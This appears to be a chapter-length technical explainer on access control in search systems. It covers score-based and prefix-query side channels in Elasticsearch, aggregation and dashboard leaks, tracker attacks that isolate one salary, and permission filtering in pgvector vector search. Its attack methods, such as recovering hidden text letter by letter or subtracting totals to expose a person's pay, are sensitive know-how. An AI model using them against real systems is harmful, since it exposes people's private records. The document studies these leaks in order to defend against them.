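Wang and colleagues were the first to demonstrate the attack on live services. They began with their own copy of Elasticsearch 2.3.4 and two users, Alice and Bob. Alice stored a document containing a unique word. Her document's score for that word fell when Bob stored a document with the same word, and fell further as he added more. After the researchers deleted Bob's documents, the score returned to its original value.

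The scores changed in the same way whether the filter was in Alice's query or in a filtered alias, so restricting the candidates inside the engine did not stop the leak.

Wang and colleagues found the same leak in the database MySQL and in five hosted search services, including two from Amazon. They did not find it in PostgreSQL or four other systems, and they attribute this mainly to separate indexes for different customers.

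A service as large as GitHub posed difficulties that Büttcher and Clarke's calculation could not handle:

- **Shards.** GitHub divided its index into many shards, each with its own document frequencies. An attacker's document could reveal only what other documents on the same shard contained, and GitHub did not show which shard a document was on.
- **Noise.** Other users constantly added and removed files, so the same search gave a slightly different score almost every time.
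- **An unknown formula.** GitHub did not publish the details of its scoring.
- **Slow deletion.** Elasticsearch marks deleted documents and removes them later. An attacker's own deleted test documents could therefore continue to affect the frequencies.

Wang and colleagues needed no formula because they compared two scores of the same document. They put the word of interest and a random string in one document and searched for each. If the document scored clearly lower for the word of interest, another document on the shard contained that word. This method works with any scoring formula that gives less weight to more common words.

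The comparison also worked despite the noise in GitHub's scores, which varied only between about 9.0496 and 9.0499 in one series of repeated searches. When a second document contained the word, the score fell from 9.04 to 8.84.

The researchers could use the same method to tell whether two of their own documents were on the same shard, because a random string placed in both would score lower if they were. They created 1,026 repositories and kept one on each shard they found. After 104 hours they had found 191 shards, and the last 100 repositories had all landed on shards they already knew. If GitHub had used 200 shards, the chance of finding no new ones in those last 100 repositories would have been about 1 per cent, so they had probably found nearly all of them.

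### What the experiments found

To avoid spying on GitHub's users, Wang and colleagues targeted documents in their own accounts and searched only for random strings.

To estimate how many hidden documents contained a word, the researchers fitted a curve to the scores of other words, which they had placed in a known number of documents. For true counts from 0 to 999, the average error was about two documents, or 0.4 per cent. Only about a tenth of the estimates were exactly right, so GitHub's noise made them less precise than Ben's in the example. But an attacker could still track how words such as the name of a software package, or an identifier that one company uses in all its files, spread over time.

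In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether the attack could detect individual words. They hid 50 random strings in a document, then tested the attack on those strings mixed with 50 others that they had not stored anywhere. In 50 repetitions, the attack identified every hidden string and raised no false alarms. Finding the right shard took 19 minutes on average.

These strings were long enough that nobody else would have used them. Real secrets are often shorter, so Wang and colleagues also searched three shards for thousands of random strings of each length. Nearly all strings of four or five characters already occurred in somebody's documents. Matches were still fairly common at eight characters, fell below 0.5 per cent at nine, and disappeared at eleven. Numbers produced more matches than letters.

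Wang and colleagues count these matches as false positives because an attacker cannot tell whose document contains the word. A search for "falcon" on GitHub would therefore reveal almost nothing about a particular company. If Ben got the same result from his index of 1,000 documents from a single company, he would learn that the project exists. A small private index has fewer unrelated documents to obscure the signal, and usually fewer shards and less noise.

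GitHub's limit of 5,000 searches an hour also slowed the attack, so one account could test only about 120,000 words a day on one shard. Wang and colleagues estimate that an attacker who knew the first six and last four digits of a credit card number could find the rest in less than a day. Six unknown digits allow a million combinations, which would take more than eight days to test at that rate, so the estimate is right only if the attacker uses the card's check digit to exclude nine tenths of them. The attack could not recover long cryptographic keys, because it could test only whole words. Numbers written with hyphens were also harder to find, because the engine splits them into short pieces that occur in many documents.

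The researchers also tested two smaller services. On Orchestrate.io, a hosted database, they found 50 shards in 12 hours and estimated frequencies with an average error of about 2.2 per cent. Xen.do let people search their accounts on other services, such as Gmail and Dropbox, in one place. It used the same shards for all these services, so a customer who had connected only Dropbox could have tested for words in other customers' email. Xen.do took 20 to 30 minutes to index a change, which limited the experiment to a small amount of data.

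On GitHub's website, which showed results without scores, Wang and colleagues tried a version of the attack that uses only rank order. Two of their documents changed places in the results after they added the test word to a hidden document. The same attack failed on Orchestrate.io because its scoring formula weighted words by their position in the query. The GitHub test confirms that rank order can leak information about hidden documents on a live service, but it was brief and gave no error rates.

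### Countermeasures and their costs

| Countermeasure | What scores or ranks can still reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Return results without scores | Word frequencies, through the order of results | Programs can no longer use the scores |
| Keep a separate index for each user or customer | Nothing about other people's documents | More storage and administration, and less reliable frequencies for people with few documents |
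| Turn off scoring and ranking | Nothing | Users lose the most relevant results first |
| Put sensitive words in fields that don't affect ranking | Words in all other fields | Somebody has to identify the sensitive words |
| Compute frequencies from the documents the user can read | Nothing, if every statistic comes from those documents | Slower searches for users who can read most documents |
| Take frequencies from public documents | Nothing in ordinary word searches | Weights that may not suit the private documents |

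An application can hide scores, stop ranking by relevance or pay for more indexes. Unless the application does its own ranking, only the engine can change which documents the frequencies cover. Separate indexes were expensive on hosted services at the time. Swiftype charged $299 a month for a plan with one index and $999 for a plan with up to three.

Wang and colleagues doubt that query integration suits large cloud services, because every shard would have to store permission data. They prefer to take the frequencies from a public collection, such as GitHub's public repositories. The engine would look up each word in a separate table and treat words missing from it as if they occurred in one document. Private documents would then not affect the weights, and the existing permission filter could stay unchanged.

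This method's frequency table would take only about 250 megabytes for the whole English Wikipedia, which has 14.5 million different terms. In small tests, the method made searches about 1 per cent slower. To measure the effect on quality, Wang and colleagues ran 150 queries on a collection of about 530,000 documents, for which human judges had marked the relevant results. They replaced the collection's own frequencies with those from the Enron emails, a public set of messages from the bankrupt energy company. With BM25, the share of relevant documents among the first five results fell from 44 to 43 per cent. The other measures did not change when rounded to two decimal places.

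The experiment used ordinary English text, and according to the paper, the results may not apply to code. A company's internal vocabulary could cause similar trouble. If all 40 of Ben's documents contain the name of his team's server, searching for that name doesn't help him find the one he needs. But scoring based on public word frequencies would give the name a high weight in every search that includes it, because it is extremely rare in public text.

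Xen.do removed scores immediately after the researchers' report, which stops the simpler attack but not necessarily the one based on rank order. GitHub passed the report to Elastic, which left the work to its customers, suggesting that they use separate indexes, turn off scoring and ranking, or keep sensitive words in unranked fields. Elastic acknowledged that separate indexes could cost large services too much. Orchestrate.io's owner announced that it would close the service in March 2017.

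### GitHub and Elasticsearch since 2017

GitHub later built its own code search engine, Blackbird. GitHub (2023) says that general search products had been slow to index code, expensive to run and poor for users, and doesn't give the leak as a reason. Blackbird adds the user's permissions to each query and checks them again before returning results. It numbers documents by a precomputed ranking, so it can read the best ones first and stop early. This suggests that word frequencies matter less than in Elasticsearch, but GitHub doesn't explain how it scores results for the final sort. GitHub's *The new code search and code view is now generally available* (2023) announced the release to all users in May 2023.

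GitHub has also tightened the limits for programs that search code. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for search* states that code search requires a login, and it gives the limit as nine requests a minute in one place and ten in another. At ten a minute, an account could test 14,400 words a day, about an eighth of the earlier number. The example response still includes a score, but its value is 1.

Elasticsearch still has the leak. A 2026 version of Elastic's documentation states that the engine computes scores "without taking the role query into account" and that users under DLS could "count how many inaccessible documents contain a given term". Ben can therefore count the falcon documents even under a correctly written role. Under Elasticsearch's current default formula, a version of BM25, the scores for his two words would differ by ln(7.5/1.5), about 1.61, times a length factor that is the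 same for both documents.

Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, found a way to extract much more with the queries behind autocomplete, which match the beginning of a word. Wang and colleagues had wondered whether phrase or wildcard searches could improve their own attack, but had not found a way. Espiritu and Cash tested Elasticsearch 9.3.3 and OpenSearch 3.6.0 with DLS switched on.

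When such a query contains "fal", the engine looks up indexed words that begin with those letters, including words that occur only in hidden documents. In the default setup, it adds the weights of up to 50 of these words to the score. Ben can therefore learn from the score of his own document that a hidden word begins with "fal", then extend the prefix one letter at a time. Elasticsearch turns off suggesters for users under DLS, but it still runs these queries.

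This removes the main limit of the 2017 attack. Guessing an unknown ten-letter string all at once could take 26^10 attempts, about 141 trillion, but finding it letter by letter takes at most 260 prefix tests, 26 for each position. Long passwords and keys are therefore no longer safe merely because they are hard to guess.

Espiritu and Cash hid 1,000 Enron emails behind a DLS role and recovered all 10,179 different words in about 40 minutes. They had stored the emails in a type of field designed for search-as-you-type, which also indexes sequences of two, three and four words. In six hours, with about 32 million queries sent in batches, they recovered all of these sequences without an error. In a separate test with ten emails, joining overlapping sequences produced long readable passages, one of which included a login name and a password. Büttcher and Clarke's idea of reconstructing a file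 word by word had become practical, at least in a laboratory.

Espiritu and Cash acknowledge that the conditions favoured the attacker. The index had a single shard, nobody else changed it during the attack, and the attacker's computer was in the same data-centre zone. The attacker could also add documents and send almost any kind of query. An intranet page with a plain search box would allow far fewer queries, and the reconstruction has not been tested through such a page. The attack is more realistic for analysts with direct access to the engine, or for an intruder who has taken over a program with such access.

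Frequencies from public documents would not fully prevent this attack, because the number of completions the engine adds to the score would still depend on hidden documents. Espiritu and Cash propose that the engine complete a word only from terms the user can see. Alternatively, the engine could leave the weights out of these scores. This would not change the order of results for a single autocomplete query, since every result receives the same weight.

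Espiritu and Cash reported the problem to both developers in January 2026. OpenSearch acknowledged the report, and Elastic replied that it considered the vulnerabilities a low priority for the time being. Espiritu and Cash found no evidence that GitHub had patched its system in response to the earlier attack.

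## Counts, aggregations and dashboards in Elasticsearch and Kibana

Elasticsearch can also return counts directly, through aggregations, so Ben may not need to work backwards from a ranking score. Kibana draws most of its charts from aggregations. Elastic warns that users under document-level security (DLS) can write searches that count hidden documents and reveal terms found only in those documents. The manual for version 8.3 did not include this warning, although it already listed the problem with ranking scores.

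### Which requests include hidden documents

The warning doesn't list any requests, but ordinary aggregations appear to respect the role query. According to a reply in *X-Pack Document Level Security issue*, a thread on Elastic's forum, the engine caches a set of bits marking the documents each role may read. If Ben counts documents by month, the engine should count only the marked ones, and his monthly figures should add up to 40.

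A change to the source code supports this. The "terms" aggregation lists the values of a field and counts the documents that contain each one. Elastic developer nik9000 (2021) made it faster by reading the counts from the index's metadata instead of going through the documents. The engine takes this shortcut only if several conditions hold, including that the user is not under DLS, presumably because the stored counts would include hidden documents.

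The terms aggregation could still leak the values themselves. Elastic's *Terms aggregation* describes a parameter, `min_doc_count`, that sets the smallest count for which the engine returns a value. It is normally 1, and at 0 the engine also returns values that no matching document contains. Suppose Ben's role lets him read the `project` field, and 25 of his documents belong to "billing" and 15 to "search". With the parameter at 0, he could also see "falcon" with a count of 0. That count is correct for his documents, but the name comes from somebody else's. A value with a count of 0 may occur only in deleted documents, so Ben can't be sure that a falcon document still exists.

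Two forum threads show how the engine collected such values. In *Elasticsearch aggregation query ignores parent filter when setting min_doc_count to 0*, a user had limited an aggregation to one type of document, but changing `min_doc_count` from 1 to 0 returned values from every type. In *Elasticsearch: Slow query with min_doc_count=0 on field aggregation*, the same change slowed a query on 20 billion documents from 200 milliseconds to 30 seconds. According to a reply, the engine had to visit all documents to collect every term in the index. Both threads concern ordinary filters, but Elastic's later changes suggest that DLS had the same weakness.

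Elastic introduced stricter rules for these aggregations in versions 7.17.22 and 8.14.0. The setting that restores the old behaviour has `force_terms_aggs_to_exclude_deleted_docs` in its name. This suggests that the engine now leaves out values found only in deleted documents and treats hidden documents as deleted for this purpose.

The same releases restricted the "validate" request, which checks a query without running it and can show the query as the engine would execute it. For a search for words beginning with "fal", the output could include "falcon". An administrator can switch off either restriction, which would probably reopen the leak.

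The "significant terms" aggregation fits Elastic's warning most closely. It finds values that are unusually common in the search results compared with a background, by default the entire index. Elastic's *Significant terms aggregation* gives an example with crime records from all British police forces. Bicycle thefts made up 3,640 of the 47,347 crimes recorded by the British Transport Police (nearly 8 per cent), but 66,799 of the 5,064,554 crimes in the whole index (about 1 per cent). The response contains all four numbers. An analyst whose role covered only the British Transport Police could subtract 3,640 from 66,799 and learn that the other forces had recorded 63,159 bicycle thefts.

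This assumes that DLS does not change the background count, which is reasonable because the engine reads a count it has already computed for each term, much as it does when it calculates ranking scores. To count the falcon documents, Ben needs one document of his own with "falcon" in the `project` field. He searches for that document, lowers the minimum count from its default of 3 to 1, and receives a background count of 7, which includes six documents hidden from him. The count may be too high, since it can include deleted documents. In *JLH score calculation*, another forum thread, a user with 112,943 documents found that the engine had used a background count of 152,188, which included 39,245 deleted documents.

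A request can include a "background filter", which makes the engine count within a narrower set of documents at query time. This may avoid the leak, but Ben can leave the filter out if he writes the request himself.

A document filter does not hide field names such as `falcon_budget`, because each index has one list of fields for all its documents. Field-level security (FLS) can hide them. Some requests also reveal the names of indexes. Elastic notes that a request for several documents at once returns a particular error if an index does not exist, even to users with no right to know. If Ben tries `falcon-2026` and gets a different error, he knows that the index exists.

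### Finding one salary by subtraction

Totals can reveal individual records even if the filter has no flaw. Suppose a payroll page shows the total pay of any group of employees but no individual salaries. A team of ten earns 1,000,000 in total. When Ben excludes Carol from the group, the total falls to 880,000, so she earns 120,000. If the page doesn't let him exclude people, he can wait until Carol leaves and compare the totals before and after, as long as nobody else's pay has changed.

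An ordinary sum under DLS does not have this weakness, because it covers only salaries that Ben could read one by one. But neither DLS nor FLS can let a user see totals without the records behind them. To publish totals more widely than salaries, a company has to compute them with someone else's rights, for instance in a scheduled report. Ben can then subtract one published total from another.

Refusing totals for small groups is an obvious defence, but it would not protect Carol. With a minimum of five people, Ben's two totals would both be allowed, because they cover ten people and nine. Elasticsearch's `min_doc_count` can hide values with few documents, but whoever writes the request chooses the number. In *Enforce minimum hit count on all queries by default*, a forum user named Srini asked whether an administrator could impose a minimum on everyone, and then planned to write an extension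 that would replace a response with an empty one if too few documents matched.

### Why minimum group sizes fail

*The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that this problem affects almost all statistical databases, which answer questions about groups but not about individuals. Its example is an invented college with 12 employees. One of them, Dodd, is the only female professor of computer science, and her salary is secret.

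If a database refuses queries about groups of fewer than k people, it must also refuse queries about groups that leave out fewer than k people. Otherwise, subtracting one total from another can reveal one person's salary. For example, the salaries of all 12 employees total $194,000, and the salaries of the 11 who aren't female computer science professors total $179,000. The $15,000 difference is the salary of Dodd, the only female computer science professor.

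Even with both limits, Ben can use a "tracker", a group large enough for the database to answer questions about it. He combines it with the small group he is interested in and then cancels it out. If C is the small group and T is the tracker, the formula is:

total(C) = total(C or T) + total(C or not T) − total(everyone)

The first two totals on the right together count everybody once and the members of C twice. Subtracting the total for everyone leaves C. Ben can get that last total by adding the totals for T and not T, which are both allowed. In the college example, C contains only Dodd, and the men can serve as the tracker:

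| Group | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 7 | $104,000 |
| Women | 5 | $90,000 |
| Men and female computer science professors | 8 | $119,000 |
| Women and female computer science professors | 5 | $90,000 |

The last two totals add up to $209,000 and the first two to $194,000, so Dodd earns the difference, $15,000. The database would still answer all four queries even if it refused any query about a group smaller than four people or larger than eight.

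Denning and colleagues proved that a single tracker works for every possible C in the database if the tracker contains at least 2k people and leaves out at least 2k. Each forbidden total then takes at most six permitted queries, which a script or an agent could send in seconds. The method also works for counts and other statistics built from sums. A pair of trackers extends the guarantee to values of k up to a third of the database, and other combinations often work beyond that. With k set to a third, a database of 12 people would answer questions only about groups of four to eight, which would make it much less useful without making it safe.

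Finding a tracker is usually easy. Denning and colleagues cite an estimate by Jan Schlörer, who had studied a medical database, that often more than 99 per cent of possible groups qualify as trackers. The estimate assumes that every value in a category is equally common, which is rarely true of real data, but Ben needs only one tracker.

Permission filters don't address this kind of inference because they are applied to each query separately. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, objected that access controls have "no notion of a history of information already given out". A system that kept such a history could refuse Ben's second total, but he could ask a colleague to request it.

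The remaining defences make the totals less flexible or less exact. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, by Denning and Schlorer, also describes publishing totals only for fixed groups, computing each answer from a random sample, and adding noise. If the noise is different each time, Ben can repeat the query and average the answers to reduce it. Fixed groups suit dashboards better, because the company can put the team totals in a separate index and give viewers no access to the salaries. Viewers can then isolate a team but not a person. However, Denning and colleagues assume that the data stay the same during an attack, whereas a payroll changes whenever somebody joins or leaves.

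### Whose rights a dashboard uses

Each panel in a Kibana dashboard stores a query and instructions for displaying the results. Which access rights apply depends on how those results reach the viewer.

| How Ben receives the data | Whose rights determine what it contains |
|---|---|
| He opens a dashboard under his own login | Ben's |
| He receives a scheduled report | Those of the account that the schedule uses |
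| He receives an alert from a Kibana rule | Those of the person who last saved the rule, as they stood at the time |
| He opens an embedded dashboard with anonymous access | Those of one account that all visitors share |
| He searches an index of summaries | The creator's for the original documents, and Ben's for the summaries |

The first case is the safest. Kibana sends the panel's query under Ben's login, so Elasticsearch applies his role. The same dashboard can show his manager 1,000 documents and Ben 40. The role doesn't filter the dashboard's own text, though, so a panel titled "Falcon spending" reveals the project's name even if the chart is empty.

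Dashboards also make caching harder, because many people with different rights send identical queries. Elasticsearch turns off its request cache for users under DLS or FLS if the role query uses a stored script, or if a search covers both local and remote indexes. Elastic doesn't give a reason, but it may be that the engine can't determine in these cases whether two users have the same filter.

Kibana can also start a slow query and collect the results later. Elasticsearch returns the results only to the user or API key that started the query. It identifies users by their username and details of their realm. Elastic acknowledges that an external directory could in theory map two people to the same username, in which case this check would not tell them apart.

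A report is a file, so Elasticsearch no longer controls who reads it. If a payroll manager schedules a weekly PDF of a dashboard and adds Ben to the mailing list, Ben receives totals computed with the manager's permissions. Elasticsearch does not apply Ben's own role, because he never sends a query. The company has to check the recipients against the permissions of the account that produces the report.

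Alerts raise a similar problem. A Kibana rule runs a query at intervals and sends a message when a condition holds, such as more than five new documents about falcon. Kibana gives the rule an API key with the rights of the person who saved it. A message to Ben can therefore reveal the existence of documents he isn't allowed to read, even if it contains only a count. If Ben corrects a spelling mistake in the rule and saves it, the rule runs with his rights, so the query no longer finds any falcon documents and the alert stops without an error message.

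With anonymous access, Kibana logs every visitor in under one account. This is useful for embedding a dashboard in an intranet page, but the role query then applies the same filter to Ben and the payroll manager. If the page adds a filter to the dashboard's URL to limit each visitor to their own department, Ben can edit the URL and remove it. The shared account should therefore have access only to data every visitor may see, and the URL filter should serve only as a convenience.

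A "transform" is a job that groups documents and writes a summary of each group to a second index. It runs with the rights its creator had when setting it up. Suppose an administrator creates one that reads all pay records and writes documents like this to an index called `team-pay`:

```json
{
  "team": "falcon",
  "people": 10,
  "total_pay": 1000000
}
```

Ben's role query covers only the original index. If another role lets him read `team-pay` without a query, he sees every team's data. Elastic prevents users under DLS from cloning an index, but an administrator who creates a transform can produce a similar result by accident. Rollups, an older, deprecated feature, also write summaries to a separate index.

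If the administrator copies the role query to the new index, Ben will see nothing, because the query tests the field `group_id` and the summaries no longer have one. The transform has to group the records by `group_id` as well as by team, so that each summary has a `group_id` for the role query to test. This works only if all records in a summary belong to the same group. If a total combines records from engineering and payroll, the original permissions don't determine who may see it, so somebody has to decide.

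### Totals that look complete

A filter can also mislead the people it restricts if they take a filtered total for the full one. Suppose a team leader may read nine of her team's ten pay records. A panel titled "Total team pay" shows her 880,000, with no sign that a salary is missing. If she uses that number to plan next year's budget, she will be 120,000 short. A filtered list of the records would also be incomplete, but each record in it would still be correct.

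In 1974, Michael Stonebraker and Eugene Wong proposed the technique behind such answers, in which the database rewrites each query into a form that cannot violate the permissions (Byun, 2004, *Access Control by Query Modification*). The rest of the system can then process the query without considering permissions.

Rizvi, Mendelzon and colleagues (2004), in *Extending query rewriting techniques for fine-grained access control*, called this approach the Truman model, after the film about a man who doesn't know that his world is a television set. Kanza, Mendelzon and colleagues, in *Authorization-Transparent Access Control for XML Under the Non-Truman Model*, illustrate the problem with a student, Alice, who may see only her own grades. When she asks for the highest grade in her database course, the system returns her own highest grade, and she may conclude that she is the best in the class.

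If Q is the user's query, D the whole database and D_u the part the user may read, the system runs a modified query Q_s such that:

Q_s(D) = Q(D_u)

This also guarantees view consistency, because the answer depends only on documents the user may read. The team leader's 880,000 passes the test because it ignores the tenth salary. The test protects the hidden record but does not check whether she understands the number.

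In the alternative, the Non-Truman model, the system either answers a query in full or rejects it. It rejects Alice's query but would answer a query for her own highest grade. In the test proposed by Rizvi and colleagues, the system accepts a query if it could compute the same answer using only "authorised views", which are stored queries that define what the user may see. The strict version of the test requires the two answers to agree for every possible state of the database. A weaker version requires this only for states in which the user's views would return the same results as they do now. Kanza and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide for every query whether it passes the test, so a practical system may have to reject some harmless queries.

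Rejecting a search can also leak information if the engine does so only when a hidden document matches. Ben would get an error for "falcon" and an empty page for a random string, so he would know that hidden documents about falcon exist. To prevent this, the engine must decide whether to reject a search using only the query, the permissions and the data Ben can already read.

*Blockaid* (2022) applies the idea to web applications. The system intercepts each database query, checks it against the policy, and blocks it if it doesn't comply, to avoid "partial, and potentially misleading, results". Its developers assume that queries which break the rules are rare in production because programmers will have found most of them in testing. This is plausible for an application with a fixed set of pages, but less so for Kibana, where users write their own queries and one dashboard may serve people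 with many different roles. Under strict rejection, the team leader and nearly everyone else who opened the dashboard would see an error instead of a total.

Elasticsearch follows the Truman model for searches and ordinary aggregations. A company can reduce the confusion by retitling the panel "Total pay in the records you can read" and showing the number of records beside it. The team leader knows her team has ten members, so she will notice if the count is nine. For Ben, the panel can safely show "40 documents" but not "40 of 1,000", because the second number would change if somebody added a document he may not read.

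## Vector search: row-level security in PostgreSQL and its alternatives

PostgreSQL's row-level security can protect embeddings much as Elasticsearch protects documents. The pgvector extension stores embeddings in ordinary tables, so the permission rule on a table (a "policy") also covers searches by meaning. But these searches are usually approximate, and a filter can make them miss documents that Ben is allowed to read.

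### A policy on a table of embeddings

In Supabase's *RAG with Permissions*, a guide from a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, each document consists of several sections with one embedding each. A version for Ben's company could look like this:

```sql
create table sections (
  id          bigint primary key,
  document_id bigint not null,
  body        text,
  embedding   vector(384)
);

alter table sections enable row level security;

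create policy permitted_readers on sections
  for select to authenticated
  using (document_id in (
    select r.document_id from readers r
    where r.user_id = auth.uid()
  ));
```

The table `readers` lists who may read each document. Supabase uses the database role `authenticated` for people who have logged in, and `auth.uid()` returns the current user's identifier from a login token. Ben's search then needs no permission condition of its own:

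```sql
select document_id, body
from sections
order by embedding <=> :question_embedding
limit 10;
```

The query uses the `<=>` operator, which computes the cosine distance between two embeddings, to find the ten sections closest in meaning to Ben's question. PostgreSQL adds the policy's condition to the query, so a colleague in payroll who runs the same query gets payroll's sections. Developers could write the condition into each query instead, but Supabase recommends the policy because it also covers queries they add later.

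A policy protects only its own table. In Supabase's example, the documents' names are in a second table, and the guide's code creates no policy for it. PostgreSQL runs the subquery inside a policy with the user's own rights, so Ben needs permission to read any table the subquery reads. If it reads the table of names and the administrator hasn't protected that table too, Ben can list all 1,000 names, including "Falcon budget". In the version above, if the `readers` table is unprotected, Ben can see which colleagues may read which documents.

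Programs that connect to PostgreSQL directly, rather than through Supabase's web interface, have no login token. Supabase suggests that they put the user's identifier in a session variable for the policy to read. The engine still applies the filter, but the application must supply the right identifier. If a program reuses a payroll manager's connection for Ben and doesn't change the variable, Ben searches with the manager's rights. Anyone who can run their own SQL on such a connection can set the variable to another user's identifier.

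### Who can bypass the policy

PostgreSQL ignores row-level security for superusers, for roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute, and normally for the table's owner. A developer who tests the search as the table's owner will therefore see every section, even if the policy is correct. The command `force row level security` makes the policies apply to the owner, but not to superusers or `BYPASSRLS` roles.

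Supabase's `service_role`, a role for trusted server programs, has the `BYPASSRLS` attribute. The agent in the Supabase case described in the next section used this role.

Views and functions can also bypass a policy. By default, a view reads its tables with its owner's rights, so an administrator who creates a view of `sections` could give Ben access to everything. PostgreSQL 15 added the `security_invoker` option, which makes a view use the reader's rights. Functions normally run with the caller's rights, but one marked `security definer` runs with its owner's rights. This matters for vector search because developers who use Supabase's web interface usually put the similarity query in a function.

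### Why filters harm approximate search

Yalamarthi and Pappachan describe a tension between enforcing detailed permissions correctly, finding the right results and answering quickly. Supabase's example avoids this tension because its code creates no index on the embeddings. PostgreSQL checks every row against the policy and compares the question with the permitted rows, so the results are exact. This is fast enough for 1,000 documents, but a company with millions would normally add an approximate index such as HNSW, the layered graph described in the first section.

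An HNSW search in pgvector keeps a queue of 40 candidates by default, and PostgreSQL applies the policy only to the candidates that the search returns. Ben can read 4 per cent of the documents. If permissions are independent of relevance and each document has one section, his searches turn out as follows:

| Candidates before filtering | Permitted documents on average | Chance of an empty result |
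|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | About two in three |
| 40 | 1.6 | About one in five |
| 250 | 10 | Almost none |

Even with 250 candidates, more than four in ten of Ben's searches would find fewer than ten documents. The recall model of Zhong and colleagues has the same form. Until recall begins to level off, it equals the number of candidates times the share of permitted documents, divided by the number of results the user wants. With pgvector's default of 40 candidates, Ben's recall for ten results would be 40 × 0.04 / 10, or 0.16.

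Permissions are rarely independent of relevance, because departments write mostly about their own work. Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases*, measure this with the ratio r between the share of permitted documents near the query and their share in the whole collection. They convert it to a scale from −1 to 1:

ρ = (r − 1) / (r + 1)

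If Ben can read half of the documents closest to an engineering question, r is 0.5/0.04 = 12.5 and ρ is 0.85. If he can read none of the documents closest to a question about falcon, ρ is −1. In tests of three systems on films and reviews, recall was higher for queries with a higher ρ, while speed stayed the same. A company that tests its search only with typical questions from each department could therefore overestimate recall for other questions.

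Since version 0.8.0, pgvector has offered an "iterative scan", which developers have to switch on. If too few candidates pass the filter, the search resumes from those it had set aside and fetches another batch. This returns more results but takes longer, and the search can still return too few if it reaches its limit on the number of rows it visits.

### Filtering while the search walks the graph

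An engine can also check permissions during the search, but it can't simply skip forbidden documents. If each document in the graph links to 16 others, Ben can read on average only 0.64 of those 16, so a search confined to documents he can read would soon run out of links to follow.

One solution is to walk through forbidden documents but leave them out of the results. Amanbayev and colleagues found that this works poorly in the search library FAISS, because permitted and forbidden documents share one queue. If the filter excludes nine documents in ten, forbidden ones fill most of the queue and recall drops sharply. The vector database Milvus keeps a separate queue for each kind, and its recall stayed nearly perfect when only 5 to 10 per cent of the documents passed the filter.

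When a neighbouring document is forbidden, another method, ACORN, checks that document's own neighbours. Two steps can reach 256 documents, and Ben can read about ten of them, so the search can usually continue.

Filtering a vector search takes more work in PostgreSQL than in a search library. *An In-Depth Study of Filter-Agnostic Vector Search on a PostgreSQL Database System* (Lu, Caminal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the database stores the graph in fixed-size pages. To filter a document, it must first fetch the document's index page, which contains the location of the table row with the permissions. With 16 links per document, a search that looks two links ahead can require 1 + 16 + 256 = 273 index pages for a single step.

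Lu and colleagues tested several methods in a commercial system compatible with PostgreSQL and found that the overhead of fetching pages and checking filters often cancelled out ACORN's theoretical advantage over an index that groups embeddings into clusters. They also found that an HNSW search could take ten times as long in pgvector as in a standalone library. The difference depended on how many documents passed the filter, so the fastest method in a library may not be the fastest in a database.

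Amanbayev and colleagues also found advantages for cluster indexes. They recommend considering IVFFlat, pgvector's cluster index, when at most about 5 per cent of rows pass the filter, and HNSW when at least about 20 per cent do. Their experiments used numerical filters, such as a minimum film rating, and kept all data in memory. A permission policy with a subquery could behave differently.

### Exact search among the permitted documents

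As explained in the first section, the system can avoid the shortfall by finding Ben's 40 documents first and searching only those. The resulting list is also view-consistent, because the other 960 documents affect neither which results he gets nor their order.

Han and colleagues found that comparing every embedding was faster than an HNSW search in collections of up to about 2,600 to 3,000 embeddings. The choice between them therefore depends more on the number of permitted documents than on their share. Four per cent of ten million documents is 400,000, which is too many for a fast exact search. In some of the experiments by Lu and colleagues, filtering first was worthwhile only when less than 0.01 per cent of the rows passed. Milvus switches to exact search when the filter excludes more than 93 per cent of the embeddings.

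PostgreSQL estimates how much work each search method would take and chooses the one that takes the least. Amanbayev and colleagues found that it often chose the approximate index when an exact search would have taken about as long and found all the nearest matches. In one of their examples, asking for 21 results instead of 20 made PostgreSQL switch to exact search, which could improve the results.

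They recommend adding an ordinary index on the column that the filter tests and checking which method PostgreSQL actually uses. Even a correct row-level security policy can make searches slow or incomplete, and its wording matters because PostgreSQL can't use an ordinary index for every kind of subquery.

An application can also find the permitted documents before the vector search. *RAG with Access Control* (Maheshwar, 2026) demonstrates this with SpiceDB, a permissions database, and Pinecone, a hosted vector database. The program queries SpiceDB for the articles that a user named Kim may read and sends their identifiers to Pinecone as a filter. After Maheshwar removes Kim's access to the article about holidays and repeats the query, the language model can no longer answer a question about holidays. If the program reused the old list, it would still retrieve the article.

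### Separate partitions for each role

If many users can each read thousands of documents, a company can build a separate index for each role. Every role that can read a document needs its own copy in its index, so total storage is roughly that of a single shared index multiplied by the average number of roles per document.

Zhong and colleagues compared this design with row-level security in PostgreSQL, using a million rows of Wikipedia text and simulated permissions for 1,000 users and 100 roles. Their system, HoneyBee, is a compromise between one shared index and one index per role. It starts with a single index and repeatedly moves roles out of the largest index until it reaches a memory limit, each time choosing those that save the most search time per unit of added memory. The table shows the results for searches that return ten documents with a recall of 0.95.

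| Simulated permissions | Share of documents per user | Memory with one index per role | Memory with one index per combination of roles | HoneyBee compared with row-level security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy of departments | 3.6 per cent | 3.5 times | 3.5 times | 6 times faster with 1.4 times the memory |
| Random | 5.4 per cent | 3.8 times | 75 times | 1.3 times faster with 1.9 times the memory |
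| Job roles, up to 3 per user | 12.8 per cent | 7 times | 134 times | More than twice as fast with 3 times the memory |
| Job roles, up to 9 per user | 28.5 per cent | 7 times | 408 times | Somewhat faster with about 3 times the memory |

The memory needed for one index per role varies with the permissions, and all four multiples are well below the 27 in the first section. In the last scheme, row-level security was about as fast as one index per role because a larger share of the candidates passed the filter. HoneyBee gained most in searches for 100 results, where it was up to 13.5 times faster with 1.24 times the memory.

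HoneyBee's indexes can contain documents that some of their users aren't allowed to read, so it still filters the results after the search. The filter also protects documents if HoneyBee sends a query to the wrong index. If a company omits the filter because each index contains only one role's documents, the same mistake would reveal another role's documents to the user.

Han and colleagues divide the documents more finely, into blocks in which every document is readable by the same roles. Their system, Veda, copies or merges these blocks into groups within a storage limit. It builds HNSW indexes for large groups and uses exact search for small ones. Veda first searches the groups that contain only permitted documents. If these supply ten close matches, it can search the mixed groups less deeply.

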